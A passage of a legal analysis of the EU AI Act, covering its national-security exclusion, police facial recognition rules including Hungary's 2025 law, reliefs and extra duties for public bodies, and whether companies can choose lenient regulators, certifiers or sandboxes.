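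The result is different if the company never approaches the police and the intelligence service lends them its login for a weekend. The police are then using an excluded system for a purpose that the Act covers. Recital 24 makes them responsible for the system's compliance, but they may not have access to the documentation they need to ensure it. Constantino and van der Linden worry about this kind of repurposing, and ask what guarantees that a former military system will go through the checks for high-risk AI. The law is clear enough, but an inspector could enforce it only after learning of the loan.

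Even if the intelligence service runs the search for a burglar itself as a favour to the police, the national-security exclusion should not apply, because finding a burglar is law enforcement.

The third customer is the Finnish Border Guard, which wants to compare arriving travellers with the watchlist. Border control is one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, so the Act covers this sale too. The company has to check that its assessment covers the new setting, because a program that works on recorded street footage may do worse in a ferry terminal.

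The Court has been reluctant to accept that border work in general is national security, as Finland might argue about guarding its eastern border. Agence Europe's *Working Time Directive applies to Hungarian police officers guarding external borders* reports a 2020 ruling on an officer who patrolled Hungary's border during the migration crisis. His on-call duty fell under EU working-time law, except in exceptional circumstances. In the same month the Court held that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic could not use general appeals to security to avoid relocating asylum seekers and had to examine each person's case. A specific operation against foreign saboteurs crossing the border could well qualify for the exclusion, but routine passenger screening could not.

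If Frontex, the EU's border agency, bought the program, even the saboteur argument would be hard to make, because the Commission's guidelines place the activities of Frontex and of Europol, the EU's police agency, within the Act.

### Does a general-purpose model escape its duties?

Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" and does not mention models. The omission looks deliberate, because the exclusions for scientific research in Article 2(6) and for development before marketing in Article 2(8) refer to both AI systems and AI models.

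If the Italian defence ministry builds an intelligence-analysis tool on a general-purpose model sold across Europe, the tool is a system and can fall outside the Act. The company that developed the model must still meet all the duties of a model provider, because those duties come from putting the model on the market and do not depend on how one customer uses it.

A model that a company trains only for the ministry is a harder case. The Act's definition of making a model available covers supply for use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, and a sale to a single customer could meet that definition. If it does, under the Act's wording the company would owe the ordinary duties of a model provider, because the exclusion for systems would not exempt it.

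Italy would probably invoke the general reservation in Article 2(3), which protects its competence over national security and is not limited to AI systems. If the AI Office demanded details of a model trained on classified intercepts, Italy could also cite Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a state to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. After *Commission v Austria*, Italy would still have to explain why secrecy was necessary, for instance why the AI Office's own confidentiality rules were not enough. The duties would probably remain in law but be hard for the Commission to enforce.

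A ministry that trains its own model and keeps it in-house does not need an exclusion from the Act's duties for models, because those duties begin when a provider places a model on the market. A public body can become the provider of an AI system by putting it into service for its own use, but the Act's definition of a provider has no equivalent for models.

### What governments have done in the name of national security

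There is little evidence of how the exclusion is used, because most of that use is secret. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority announced any enforcement of the Act's bans in the year after they took effect, so no public enforcement case had tested the exclusion. The best collection of examples is in Prabu and Wisniak's *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (2026). Both work at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which campaigned against the exclusion.

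France is the clearest case in their survey. A 2015 law let the intelligence services run algorithms over large sets of communications metadata to look for signs of terrorism, and the authorities have since extended the monitoring to websites and web searches. A 2024 law added an experimental algorithm to detect foreign interference. These uses fit the Court's definition fairly well, though the public knows little about how the algorithms work or how often they are wrong.

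Other examples show how far a government might stretch the term. Spain uses a program called BOSCO to decide who receives a discount on electricity bills. When the transparency group Civio asked for its source code in 2018, the government refused, citing national security among other grounds. The Supreme Court ordered disclosure in 2025. Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, also cited national security when it refused to let its equality commissioner see an algorithm for welfare payments. BOSCO applies fixed rules, so it may not count as AI under the Act, and the dispute was about access to information. But a government that considers an electricity discount sensitive might make the same claim about a high-risk system.

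Prabu and Wisniak also discuss cases in which no government had claimed the exclusion. France justified the "smart cameras" at the 2024 Paris Olympics as a public-security measure, so the Act still applies to them. Hungary banned Pride events and turned to facial recognition to identify participants, but had not invoked national security by February 2026. Such a claim would have been weak, since walking in a banned parade does not threaten the state's essential functions.

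In EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), the Slovenian campaign group Danes je nov dan warns that authorities could avoid the limits on police by calling a protest a national-security matter and putting it under AI surveillance. The Court's definition would not permit this for an ordinary protest, but enforcing that definition would require someone to discover the surveillance and bring a case.

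Pegasus, Israeli spyware that gives its operator full access to a phone, shows how slowly outside scrutiny can reach national-security surveillance. Governments in Poland and Hungary, among others, bought it. In 2021 journalists, not regulators, revealed that its targets included opposition figures and reporters. The following year, Hungary's data protection authority concluded that the cases it had examined were lawful. Pegasus is not necessarily an AI system, but the same agencies would be the ones claiming the exclusion in Article 2(3).

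### What still binds the users of an excluded system

An AI system excluded from the AI Act can still be subject to other law. Article 2(7) preserves the EU's data protection rules, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has a national-security exclusion too, but the Court read it narrowly in 2021, in a Latvian case about drivers' penalty points. It covers only processing by state authorities to safeguard national security, or for activities of the same kind. A private company that collects data on its own initiative therefore cannot rely on the exclusion just because its customers are security agencies.

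The American company Clearview AI built a face-search database from billions of photographs on the internet. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, although Clearview said it served only intelligence and investigative agencies outside the EU. The Tampere company would face the same problem if it had scraped the photographs in its face database from the internet, even if the intelligence service were its only customer.

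Data protection law can also impose safeguards on the AI itself. The French law in *La Quadrature du Net* required telecoms companies to run automated analysis on all their users' traffic and location data. The Court allowed this only when there was a serious threat that was genuine and present or foreseeable, and subject to review by a court or an independent body. The criteria behind the analysis had to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a human had to re-examine each positive result before the authorities acted against anyone. For that kind of system, these requirements are close to the Act's rules on accuracy and human oversight.

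Vogiatzoglou thinks EU data protection law reaches very widely, applying whenever the data originally came from a private company or the police. The judgments clearly govern the company's storage, analysis or transfer of the data. They give less guidance on what an agency's own software does with the data afterwards.

Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou are more pessimistic in their joint article. If EU law applies only because a private company must process data, an agency can escape it by buying a tool such as Pegasus and operating it alone. They propose that the Court focus instead on the people whose data the agency processes, so that fundamental rights would protect them whoever did the spying. The Court has not adopted that approach, which would be hard to reconcile with the passage in *La Quadrature du Net* that leaves direct state interception to national law.

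The European Convention on Human Rights binds all 27 EU states and does not exclude national security. Under Article 8, surveillance must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, gives governments some latitude but does not let them define national security as they please. In *C.G. v Bulgaria* (2008), it held that the term could not extend to the alleged drug trafficking for which Bulgaria had expelled a man as a danger to national security.

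In *Szabó and Vissy v Hungary* (2016), the same court found that Hungary's law on secret anti-terrorist surveillance violated the Convention, partly because a minister authorised the operations without independent control. Hungary had still not fixed the law when the Pegasus revelations came five years later. The Convention sets limits, but a court generally applies them after the surveillance has begun, and the government may then take years to comply. By contrast, the AI Act requires providers to test and document the high-risk systems it covers before anyone uses them.

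National law can fill some of the gap left by the exclusion. Constantino and van der Linden describe the Dutch intelligence act of 2017, which requires the intelligence services to ensure the quality of their data and the soundness of their algorithms. They think these duties may be similar to the AI Act's requirements, so the exclusion might make little difference in the Netherlands. They are much less confident about countries whose services have a record of abuse.

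Danes je nov dan wants Slovenia to define national-security uses of AI narrowly and to list all public-sector systems, including those of the security services, in a public register. A full register would probably be too much for any intelligence agency, but the AI Act would not prevent Slovenia from creating one for excluded systems. The Act does not pre-empt national rules about those systems, so a parliament can regulate its security services' use of AI more strictly than the Act regulates other uses.

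## What may police, border and other public bodies do that companies may not?

Most of what police, border guards and welfare offices do has nothing to do with national security, so the AI Act applies to it. The Act gives public bodies lighter duties than companies in several places and heavier ones in a few.

Police may sometimes use live facial recognition in public places with a judge's permission, while companies usually may not use it. Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act bans police from identifying people this way, with some exceptions. The ban does not apply to companies, but data protection law generally forbids them to identify people by their faces without explicit consent. Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.5 million in 2021 for using cameras to spot people whom courts had barred from its shops.

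### Live facial recognition by the police

The ban covers any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, such as a street or a football stadium, whoever owns it and whether or not entry requires a ticket. Recital 19 of the Act excludes prisons and border control, so border guards can match faces at a passport checkpoint without relying on an exception. Police cannot avoid the ban by hiring a security firm, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes work that others do on their behalf.

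Police may use live identification only where it is strictly necessary for one of three aims, which Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows the Digital Omnibus left unchanged:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
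- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 listed crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence in that state is at least four years.

The last of these depends on each country's maximum sentences, so the same crime can justify a live search in one country and not in another. A government could bring a listed crime within the exception by raising its maximum sentence, but it could not add crimes to the list, which omits burglary and ordinary theft.

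The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, within limits on time and place. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though in urgent cases they may register it afterwards. A judge, or an independent authority whose decisions bind the police, must authorise each use in advance. The police may not rely on a match alone to take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. They must report each use to the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority. These authorities send yearly reports to the Commission, which publishes combined figures.

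Suppose Belgium has passed the national law that Article 5(5) requires, and someone abducts a child in Ghent at 3 p.m. on a Saturday. The police think the abductor will take her through a railway station. They can immediately start comparing faces on the station's cameras with her photograph, but must request authorisation without undue delay, and by 3 p.m. on Sunday at the latest. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. They could not use the same operation to look for people with unpaid fines.

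The urgency rule gives police 24 hours to make their request, but the Act sets no deadline for the answer, so a slow court could leave the cameras matching faces for days. A state can set a deadline in its own law, because the Act leaves the detailed procedure to the states.

Police forces probably already have to carry out a fundamental rights assessment for live use. Article 5(2), which has applied since February 2025, makes the assessment a condition of such use, although Article 27, which describes the assessment, does not apply until December 2027.

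### Which states have opted in?

Without a national law, the ban has no exceptions, even for an abduction. The law must specify which of the aims and listed crimes it covers, and how police apply for authorisation. The state must send the law to the Commission within 30 days of adopting it.

Article 5 does not require anyone to publish a list of these laws, and it is unclear how many member states have such a law. In Germany, police law is largely a matter for the federal states, so the rules can differ within the country. Hesse changed its police law in December 2024, and police in Frankfurt began live face matching around the main railway station in July 2025. Italy's Legislative Decree 160/2026 includes rules on facial recognition. Czech police switched off a face-matching system at Prague airport in 2025, after campaigners argued that it lacked a legal basis.

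These differences are lawful. A state may permit less than Article 5 does but not more, so a law that let police scan crowds for shoplifters would conflict with the Act.

Denmark is the main exception, because its treaty protocol frees it from the Act's rules on police use of biometric data. Danish law could therefore let police scan crowds for shoplifters, subject to the European Convention on Human Rights and Danish data protection rules. But Danish police still could not build a face database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, because that ban rests on the EU's internal-market power. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms this legal basis. Ireland has a similar but narrower exemption.

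### Identification from recordings

Police can also run facial recognition on recorded footage, and Article 26(10) sets much lighter rules for this.

| | Live identification | Identification from recordings |
|---|---|---|
| National law | Required | Not required |
| Crimes | 16 listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Who authorises it | A judge or an independent authority | A judge, or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review |
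| Latest time to ask | In advance; within 24 hours in urgent cases | Within 48 hours, urgent or not |
| Use without authorisation | None, apart from the urgent start | First identification of a potential suspect |
| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

The exemption for a first identification probably covers a large share of ordinary police work. If a camera in Porto films a man breaking a shop window, officers can compare his face with their photo database to learn his name without asking a judge. The exemption requires objective, verifiable facts that link him directly to the crime, and the film provides them. If they already know who he is and want to search a month of station footage to see where he has been, they need authorisation.

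Article 26(10) forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime, criminal proceedings or a missing person. Police must record each use in the case file and report on their use every year. Member states may pass stricter laws.

These rules can also start later for some forces, because older systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Police could therefore buy a face-search program in 2027 and use it for more than two years before the Act's authorisation rules apply to it. Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police, would still apply, and it allows them to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

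Because the two sets of rules differ so much, it matters where live use ends. The Act defines identification as "real-time" when the system captures, compares and identifies a face without significant delay. The definition includes short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by pausing briefly. The Commission's guidelines add that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera filmed them.

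### Hungary's 2025 law

On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament amended three laws within 24 hours and without public debate. *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, a legal analysis by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, describes the changes. They banned assemblies that depict or promote homosexuality in breach of the country's child-protection law, which in practice meant Pride marches. They also made taking part in one an infraction, the Hungarian category for minor offences, and extended facial recognition from infractions punishable by detention to all infractions, including jaywalking. The fine for attending a banned march was 200,000 forints (about €500), according to *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act* by the Euronews journalist Zsiros.

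The Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences runs the matching. It holds numerical descriptions of faces, taken from photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences and from criminal and asylum records. In its standard procedure, two of its experts must independently accept a match. In a faster procedure for infractions and police identity checks, officers connect directly to the institute's system and send a still image. The system returns references to the five closest faces, and an officer decides which of them, if any, shows the suspect.

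EDRi argues that this amounts to live identification. Hungarian police commonly film demonstrations, and the law does not require them to wait until a march is over before identifying people. An officer could take a still from the film and learn a marcher's name while the marcher was still in the street. But EDRi inferred this practice from the statutes. It had filed a freedom of information request asking the police to confirm it, and it urged the AI Office to demand the technical details.

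An officer who identifies a marcher on the spot would breach Article 5, as EDRi argues, since none of the permitted aims covers attending a banned parade. EDRi's conclusion that the Hungarian law itself breaches the Act is less secure, because Article 5(1)(h) bans a use, and a court could interpret a law that is silent on timing as allowing only later searches.

Hungary might also reply that an infraction is not a crime, so catching marchers is not "law enforcement" and the ban does not apply. EDRi points out that the Court of Justice looks at the nature of an offence and its penalty as well as its national label. The Court used that test in the Latvian case on drivers' penalty points, where it treated traffic offences as criminal for data protection purposes. Organising a banned assembly is also a crime in Hungary, punishable by up to a year in prison, and cameras used to find organisers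 film everyone else too. If Hungary were right, police would be freer to scan a crowd for jaywalkers than for murderers, which legislators can hardly have intended.

A Commission spokesperson told Euronews that the answer depended on whether the police used the software live or after the event. But Brando Benifei, one of the two members who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, said that the Act forbids using biometric cameras to identify protesters. The Commission was right on the text of the Act, because Article 5 does not cover police who wait until the evening to search their footage.

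The Commission's answer left the Hungarian police wide discretion. The rules on recordings were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus has since moved them to December 2027. Even then, they may do little to protect marchers. If attending a banned march counts as a crime, the police could treat a search for an unknown marcher's name as the first identification of a potential suspect, which needs no authorisation. The main legal obstacles would be data protection law and the right to peaceful assembly.

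Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 as a cultural event of the city council and drew a record crowd. The march in Pécs on 4 October 2025 was the first to fall fully under the new law. The police banned it, and Hungary's highest court, the Kúria, upheld the ban, but people marched anyway. In its statement *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) asked the Commission to open infringement proceedings and to seek an interim order against the law. It accused the EU of signalling by its silence that governments could ignore fundamental rights.

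A Hungarian government led by Péter Magyar then took office in May 2026, and Budapest held its Pride march on 27 June. On 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to soften the child-protection law, as Bayer (2026) reported in *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* for the German newspaper taz. A month earlier, Human Rights Watch had called the reform an important step but said more remained to be done (*Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do*, 2026).

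The current status of the facial recognition powers is unclear. Parliament had put them in statutes separate from the child-protection law, and they cover every kind of infraction, so softening that law would not repeal them. Unless parliament has also changed those statutes, Hungarian police can still use the automatic procedure for any minor offence.

### Exceptions to the other bans

The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, so it does not apply to police and border checks. An employer may not use AI to judge from employees' faces whether they are angry, except for medical or safety reasons, but a border guard may use an AI lie detector on an asylum seeker. Annex III lists such tools for police, migration and border work as high-risk, so they will be legal if they meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Yet in recital 44 the legislators expressed serious concerns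 about the scientific basis of emotion recognition. The EU had funded iBorderCtrl, a research project to develop an automated deception test for travellers.

The ban on using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion does not cover "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read literally, those words might let police software infer a suspect's religion from a face. Recital 30 suggests a much narrower exception, for tasks such as sorting images by hair or eye colour. The narrower reading fits the purpose of the ban better, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on it yet.

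The ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material has an exception for cases where national law allows the activity. The recitals to the Digital Omnibus mention authorities generating such material to investigate crime. They also mention safety tests of AI systems, so companies may benefit too. Each state's criminal law determines whether authorities or companies can rely on the exception.

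The duty in Article 50 to make clear that a chatbot is a machine does not cover systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, unless the public uses them to report offences. Police can therefore use a chatbot that poses as a teenager to catch people who groom children, if the law authorises it and protects the rights of others.

Working with foreign partners can give police more freedom. Article 2(4) exempts non-EU authorities that use AI in police cooperation with the EU or a member state, if they provide adequate safeguards. Constantino and van der Linden explain that the exemption is meant to help countries exchange information and evidence. It could also tempt a European police force to ask a partner abroad for a search that it could not easily run itself.

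### Lighter duties for high-risk systems

Other reliefs concern the high-risk duties, so they will matter only from December 2027. The Digital Omnibus left most of these provisions unchanged but rewrote the general transition rule in Article 111(2).

| Relief | Who benefits | What it removes | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single human check, Article 14(5) | Police, border, migration and asylum bodies, if EU or national law considers the second check disproportionate | Separate confirmation of a biometric match by two people | Safety |
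| Use before conformity assessment, Article 46 | Anyone with the market surveillance authority's permission; police and civil protection can start without it | The formal check before use | Timing, and safety in urgent cases |
| Non-public registration, Article 49(4) | Police, border, migration and asylum bodies | The public entry in the EU database | Openness |
| National choice on fines, Article 99(8) | Public bodies in states that limit or exclude fines | The threat of a fine | Enforcement |
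| Late deadline, Article 111(1) | Large EU databases for borders, migration and justice | The high-risk duties until the end of 2030 | Timing, and safety in the meantime |

The loss of the second human check is the most direct threat to safety. If a shop lawfully uses facial recognition to keep out banned customers, two trained people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. A state can drop this requirement for its police, although a wrong match can lead them to jail an innocent person. Hungary's automatic procedure for infractions had already replaced the agreement of two experts with the judgment of the police. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed after a program matched security footage to his driving-licence photograph. A second check would not catch every such error, since the same resemblance can mislead two people. But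 it is a small burden compared with the harm of a wrongful arrest, and states would do well to require it for arrests even if they waive it for routine searches.

Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority may let a system into use early for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. Companies can ask for this as well. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, so the provider gains time but still has to comply.

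The larger concession is that police and civil protection services may start using an unassessed program in an emergency and request permission during or after its use. If floods cut off a valley, rescuers could use such a program to decide which houses to search first, even if nobody outside the service had checked whether it works. If the authority refuses permission, they must stop at once and discard the results, but by then a rescue team may already have gone to the wrong house.

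The other states and the Commission have 15 days to object to an authorisation. The notice they receive can omit sensitive operational data about police work, so they may learn little from it.

A conformity assessment is often less independent than its name suggests. For most sensitive uses, including crime analysis and border screening, the provider checks its own system. Some biometric systems need an outside certifier. A company selling one to private customers may choose any notified body in the EU, but if the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the national market surveillance authority assesses the system instead. For these systems, that authority must be the data protection authority or a similarly independent body, which gives some protection against a state approving its own surveillance too easily.

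Most high-risk systems will appear in a public EU database, but those for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Entries there omit both the description of the data and logic that the system uses and the summary of the fundamental-rights assessment that other public bodies must provide. If a provider decides that a police system is not high-risk, the entry need not give the ground for that decision.

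The system must meet the same technical requirements either way, so this relief does not directly make it less safe, but it makes mistakes harder for journalists and researchers to find. EDRi had to rely on the wording of laws and decrees to work out how Hungary's facial recognition operates.

Article 111 also gives AI components of the EU's large databases, such as the Schengen Information System, until 31 December 2030 to comply if they were in use before August 2027. For other public authorities, the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but kept the August 2030 deadline, so the transition for sensitive uses shrank from four years to two years and eight months. But authorities also gained 16 more months to put systems into service before the duties begin.

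### Where public bodies have heavier duties

The rules for old systems are more lenient for companies than for public bodies. A bank that uses an unchanged credit-scoring program from 2026 may never have to bring it into line with the high-risk rules, because the exemption for existing systems has no end date for private-sector users. A police force with an equally old crime-analysis program has to comply by August 2030.

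Public bodies must also register their use of high-risk systems, which most private users do not have to do. They may not use a system if they find that it is missing from the EU database.

The fundamental-rights impact assessment in Article 27 is the most demanding of public bodies' extra duties. It also applies to some lenders and insurers and to private companies that provide public services, but not to systems for critical infrastructure.

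Suppose an Estonian town buys software that ranks applications for housing support. Before using it, the town must describe how the software will fit into its decisions, how long and how often it will be used, and which groups it may affect. The town must also identify the specific risks to those groups, explain who will supervise the software, and plan what to do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. National law can probably require more, if Gill-Pedro is right that a state may add to the assessments its own public bodies must make.

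The Omnibus made the assessment easier by letting a body refer to a data protection assessment it has already done instead of repeating it. Article 27 requires the town to identify risks and plan for them, but even after the Omnibus it does not forbid the town to go ahead if the risks turn out to be serious. The assessment's value will therefore depend on whether the authority that receives it reads it critically and follows up.

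A public body that ignores these duties might not be fined. Article 99(8) lets each state decide to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies. EU data protection law gives states a similar choice, and Germany used it to exempt its public authorities from fines. But the European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions up to €1.5 million for breaking one of the Act's bans.

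A state that excludes fines still has to enforce the Act by other means. Its market surveillance authority could order the Estonian town to stop using the software until it had done the assessment. This could be a stronger incentive than a fine if the town depends on the software, since a fine would only move money from one public budget to another. If a police force uses a system that the public cannot see, the authority could issue such an order only if it found out about the breach.

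## Can an AI company choose the most lenient state as its regulator?

EU law generally lets a company move to a member state because the rules there are lighter, but under the AI Act that state does not usually become the company's only regulator. National authorities will not all enforce the Act equally strictly. If a company could choose one member state as its only regulator, the strictness of the other 26 would hardly matter, and governments might compete for investment by keeping supervision light.

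### Moving for the sake of lighter rules

The leading case concerned Centros Ltd, which had never done any business. Mr and Mrs Bryde, a Danish couple living in Denmark, registered it in England and Wales in May 1992. Its share capital was £100, which they never paid in, and its registered office was a friend's home. That summer Mrs Bryde asked the Danish authorities to register a branch, through which Centros would do all its business. The authorities refused because the couple were avoiding a Danish law that required private companies to have capital of 200,000 kroner.

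In *Centros Ltd v Erhvervs* (1999), the European Court of Justice ruled for Centros, whose branch Denmark had refused to register. The Treaty's freedom of establishment lets a company formed in one member state open branches in the others. The court considered choosing the state with the least restrictive company law to be part of that freedom, so this choice cannot in itself be an abuse. Denmark argued that its minimum capital requirement protected creditors. But it admitted that it would have registered the branch if Centros had traded in England, which would not have made Danish creditors any safer. Denmark could still act against fraud.

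*Centros* lets founders choose their company law, but it does not by itself let them choose their safety regulator. The judges distinguished rules on forming a company, which the couple had avoided, from rules on carrying on a trade. A restaurant in Aarhus that belongs to an English company must still meet the hygiene rules that apply in Aarhus.

Cadbury Schweppes, a British food and drinks group, had two subsidiaries in Dublin's financial centre that raised money for the rest of the group. The tax rate there was 10% in 1996. British law taxed a parent company on the profits of subsidiaries in low-tax countries, and in 2000 the tax authority claimed £8.6 million on one subsidiary's profits for a single year. The group objected, according to the European Court of Justice's press release on the case, *United Kingdom Legislation on Controlled Foreign Companies* (2006).

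The European Court of Justice's judgment in *Cadbury Schweppes and Cadbury Schweppes Overseas* (2006) allowed the United Kingdom to apply its tax law on controlled foreign companies only to "wholly artificial arrangements". A wish to pay less tax was not enough, even if the company openly admitted it. There also had to be objective evidence, such as a lack of premises, staff and equipment, that the subsidiary carried on no genuine business. The law could therefore apply to a "letterbox" company but not to a subsidiary with a real office, even if the group could just as well have done the work in Britain.

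The two judgments are a little hard to reconcile, since Centros had nothing in England except a friend's address. The difference is probably that Centros meant to run a genuine business in Denmark, where it was opening the branch, whereas a Dublin letterbox company would only have moved profits on paper.

Fewer companies use this freedom than could. *Centros and European Company Law*, an overview by the European Corporate Governance Institute, reports that many founders in continental Europe set up British companies after the Centros judgment to do business in their home countries. Large companies showed little interest, and the trend later faded in at least some states.

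### When the home state is the only regulator

Companies gain much more from moving if EU law also makes the home state their only supervisor. Under the home-state principle of the 2000 e-commerce directive, only the state where an online service provider is established supervises it, and the other states must let its services in.

The European Court of Justice applied this principle to a 2021 Austrian law that required communication platforms, both foreign and Austrian, to set up procedures for users to report illegal content and to publish regular reports. Fines went up to €10 million. Google, Meta and TikTok, whose European companies are all in Ireland, challenged the law. *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023), the court's press release on *Google Ireland* (C-376/22), explains that Austria could not impose "general and abstract obligations" on platforms established in another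 member state, because that would encroach on Ireland's power to regulate them and expose the platforms to differing laws.

Austria could still take measures against a particular service in specific cases, for instance to protect public security, health or consumers, but it would have to notify the Commission and Ireland.

*Google Ireland* also makes it harder for a state to set its own AI rules. If Austria required every AI companion app to show a warning each hour, an app company in Ireland could invoke the e-commerce directive against the requirement, even if the AI Act allowed it.

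Together, the three judgments suggest that companies can lawfully choose their regulator wherever EU law gives supervision to the home state alone. A company needs a genuine establishment in the state it chooses, but its motive does not matter, and a large firm can easily afford an office and some staff. Data protection comes close to this model, which is why so much criticism of its enforcement has been about Ireland.

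### Why the AI Act has no home regulator

The AI Act follows product safety law instead. An Italian authority can take a dangerous toaster off Italian shelves wherever the manufacturer is based, and the Act's safeguard procedure similarly lets national authorities act against any AI system available in their market. A provider must report a serious incident involving a high-risk system to the authority of the state where it happened, even if the provider is based elsewhere. Companies and public bodies that use AI answer to the authority of the country where they use it.

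A maker of recruitment software that moves from Stuttgart to Malta hoping for fewer inspections gains little if its customers are still German employers. The German authority can demand the system's technical documentation, and can keep the software off the German market if it breaches the Act. The Maltese authority could object, but the Commission would then decide.

Moving to a lenient state can still help a company a little. German inspectors cannot search an office in Malta, so they would need help from their Maltese colleagues. They also have to notice the problem first, and a company with a few customers in each of ten countries may not be a priority for any of their authorities. The system of supervision across the 27 states is also incomplete. By March 2026, only eight states had told the Commission their single contact point for supervision, which was due in August 2025, according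 to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that cites a European Parliament briefing.

A company that delivers its AI system over the internet might try to restore home-state control by arguing that the system is an online service under the e-commerce directive. This would probably fail, because the AI Act is the later and more specific law and empowers every national authority to act. An order against one system is also much closer to the individual measures that *Google Ireland* left open than to the general duties it forbade.

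A company might also hope to limit its fines by settling quickly with a friendly authority for a small sum. Authorities must take into account any fine the company has already received from another authority for the same infringement, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence. In 2023, in a case about Volkswagen's emissions cheating (C-27/22), the Court held that Italy could not uphold a €5 million fine if a German fine of €1 billion for the same facts had become final first and the authorities had not coordinated their proceedings. For an early settlement to have this effect, the first fine would have to cover the same facts, including sales in the other countries. Even then, it would not stop other authorities from banning the system, since a ban is meant to prevent harm rather than to punish.

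### Choosing a certifier

A provider that needs a certificate from a notified body can get one in any member state. The provider pays for the assessment, so a notified body with a reputation for leniency might attract customers.

Few AI systems will need a notified body. The Digital Omnibus added to the Act a list of the AI systems for which a state can approve one. The list covers only regulated products and biometric systems for remote identification, categorisation or emotion recognition. Providers of the other Annex III systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, assess their own systems.

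Even a company selling biometric systems may assess itself if it follows harmonised standards that cover the requirements. Makers of some regulated products may do the same where the product law already allows it. Delays in the standards therefore push more companies towards notified bodies. If the standards for biometric systems are still missing in December 2027, a shop that wants new face-matching software will have to buy it from a provider with a certificate from a notified body.

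The Act also limits a provider's ability to shop around among notified bodies, the organisations that certify AI systems. The provider must declare that it has not filed the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they refuse, suspend or withdraw. The state that approved a notified body monitors it, and the Commission can investigate and ultimately withdraw the approval if the state does nothing. Other states can still act against a certified system, although their authorities may hesitate to contradict a specialist.

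The 2026 amendment removed the choice for the largest AI companies. If a high-risk system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for it and assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The Future of Life Institute's edition of the amendment shows that the provider still pays for the assessment. But the notified body answers to the Commission, which can withdraw the assignment immediately if the work is done badly.

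### Choosing a sandbox

A company's choice of state may matter most when it picks a regulatory sandbox, where it tests a system under an authority's guidance before selling it. The company remains liable for any damage it causes. But under Article 57(12), if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act. If other regulators, such as the data protection authority, took part and gave guidance, it cannot be fined under the laws they enforce either.

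This protection applies throughout the EU because the Act requires the Commission's detailed rules on sandboxes to give participation the same legal effects in every member state. Authorities and notified bodies in other states must also take a sandbox's exit report positively into account when they assess the system. A company can therefore take advice from the most lenient authority and rely on it elsewhere.

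Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, calls this risk "sandbox arbitrage". Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, reviewed the preparations of all 27 member states as of June 2025 and warned that their differing approaches could lead them to interpret the Act differently. Governments open sandboxes early partly to attract AI businesses, which gives them a reason to be welcoming. Sandboxes came from financial regulation, where they spread quickly without common EU rules, and Ahern counted fintech sandboxes in 19 member states in 2024.

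She also explains why companies may be slow to join a sandbox. Taking part is voluntary, and companies may worry about revealing confidential information. The authority cannot relax the Act's rules during the test. A system that has been through a sandbox is not presumed to comply with the Act, whereas one built to harmonised standards is. Fintech sandboxes have also taken a lot of staff time and helped only a few firms.

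Suppose a start-up in Leipzig tests its exam-marking software in a Cypriot sandbox, where officials tell it that its bias checks are good enough. After the high-risk rules start, the software goes on sale in Germany, and the German authority finds that it marks down pupils whose first language is not German. The authority can order the company to correct or withdraw the software. Whether it can also impose a fine is less clear, because Article 57(12) does not spell out when the protection from fines ends. The sensible reading is that the protection covers conduct the Cypriot officials knew about and approved, but not faults that appeared later or that the company hid from them.

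The Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office run an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises. National sandboxes remain available for the rest.

### Choosing where to put the representative

A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in a member state of its choice before it sells a high-risk system or a general-purpose model in the EU, although most open-source models are exempt. The representative keeps the technical documents available for ten years, answers the authorities, and must give up the role if the provider breaks its obligations.

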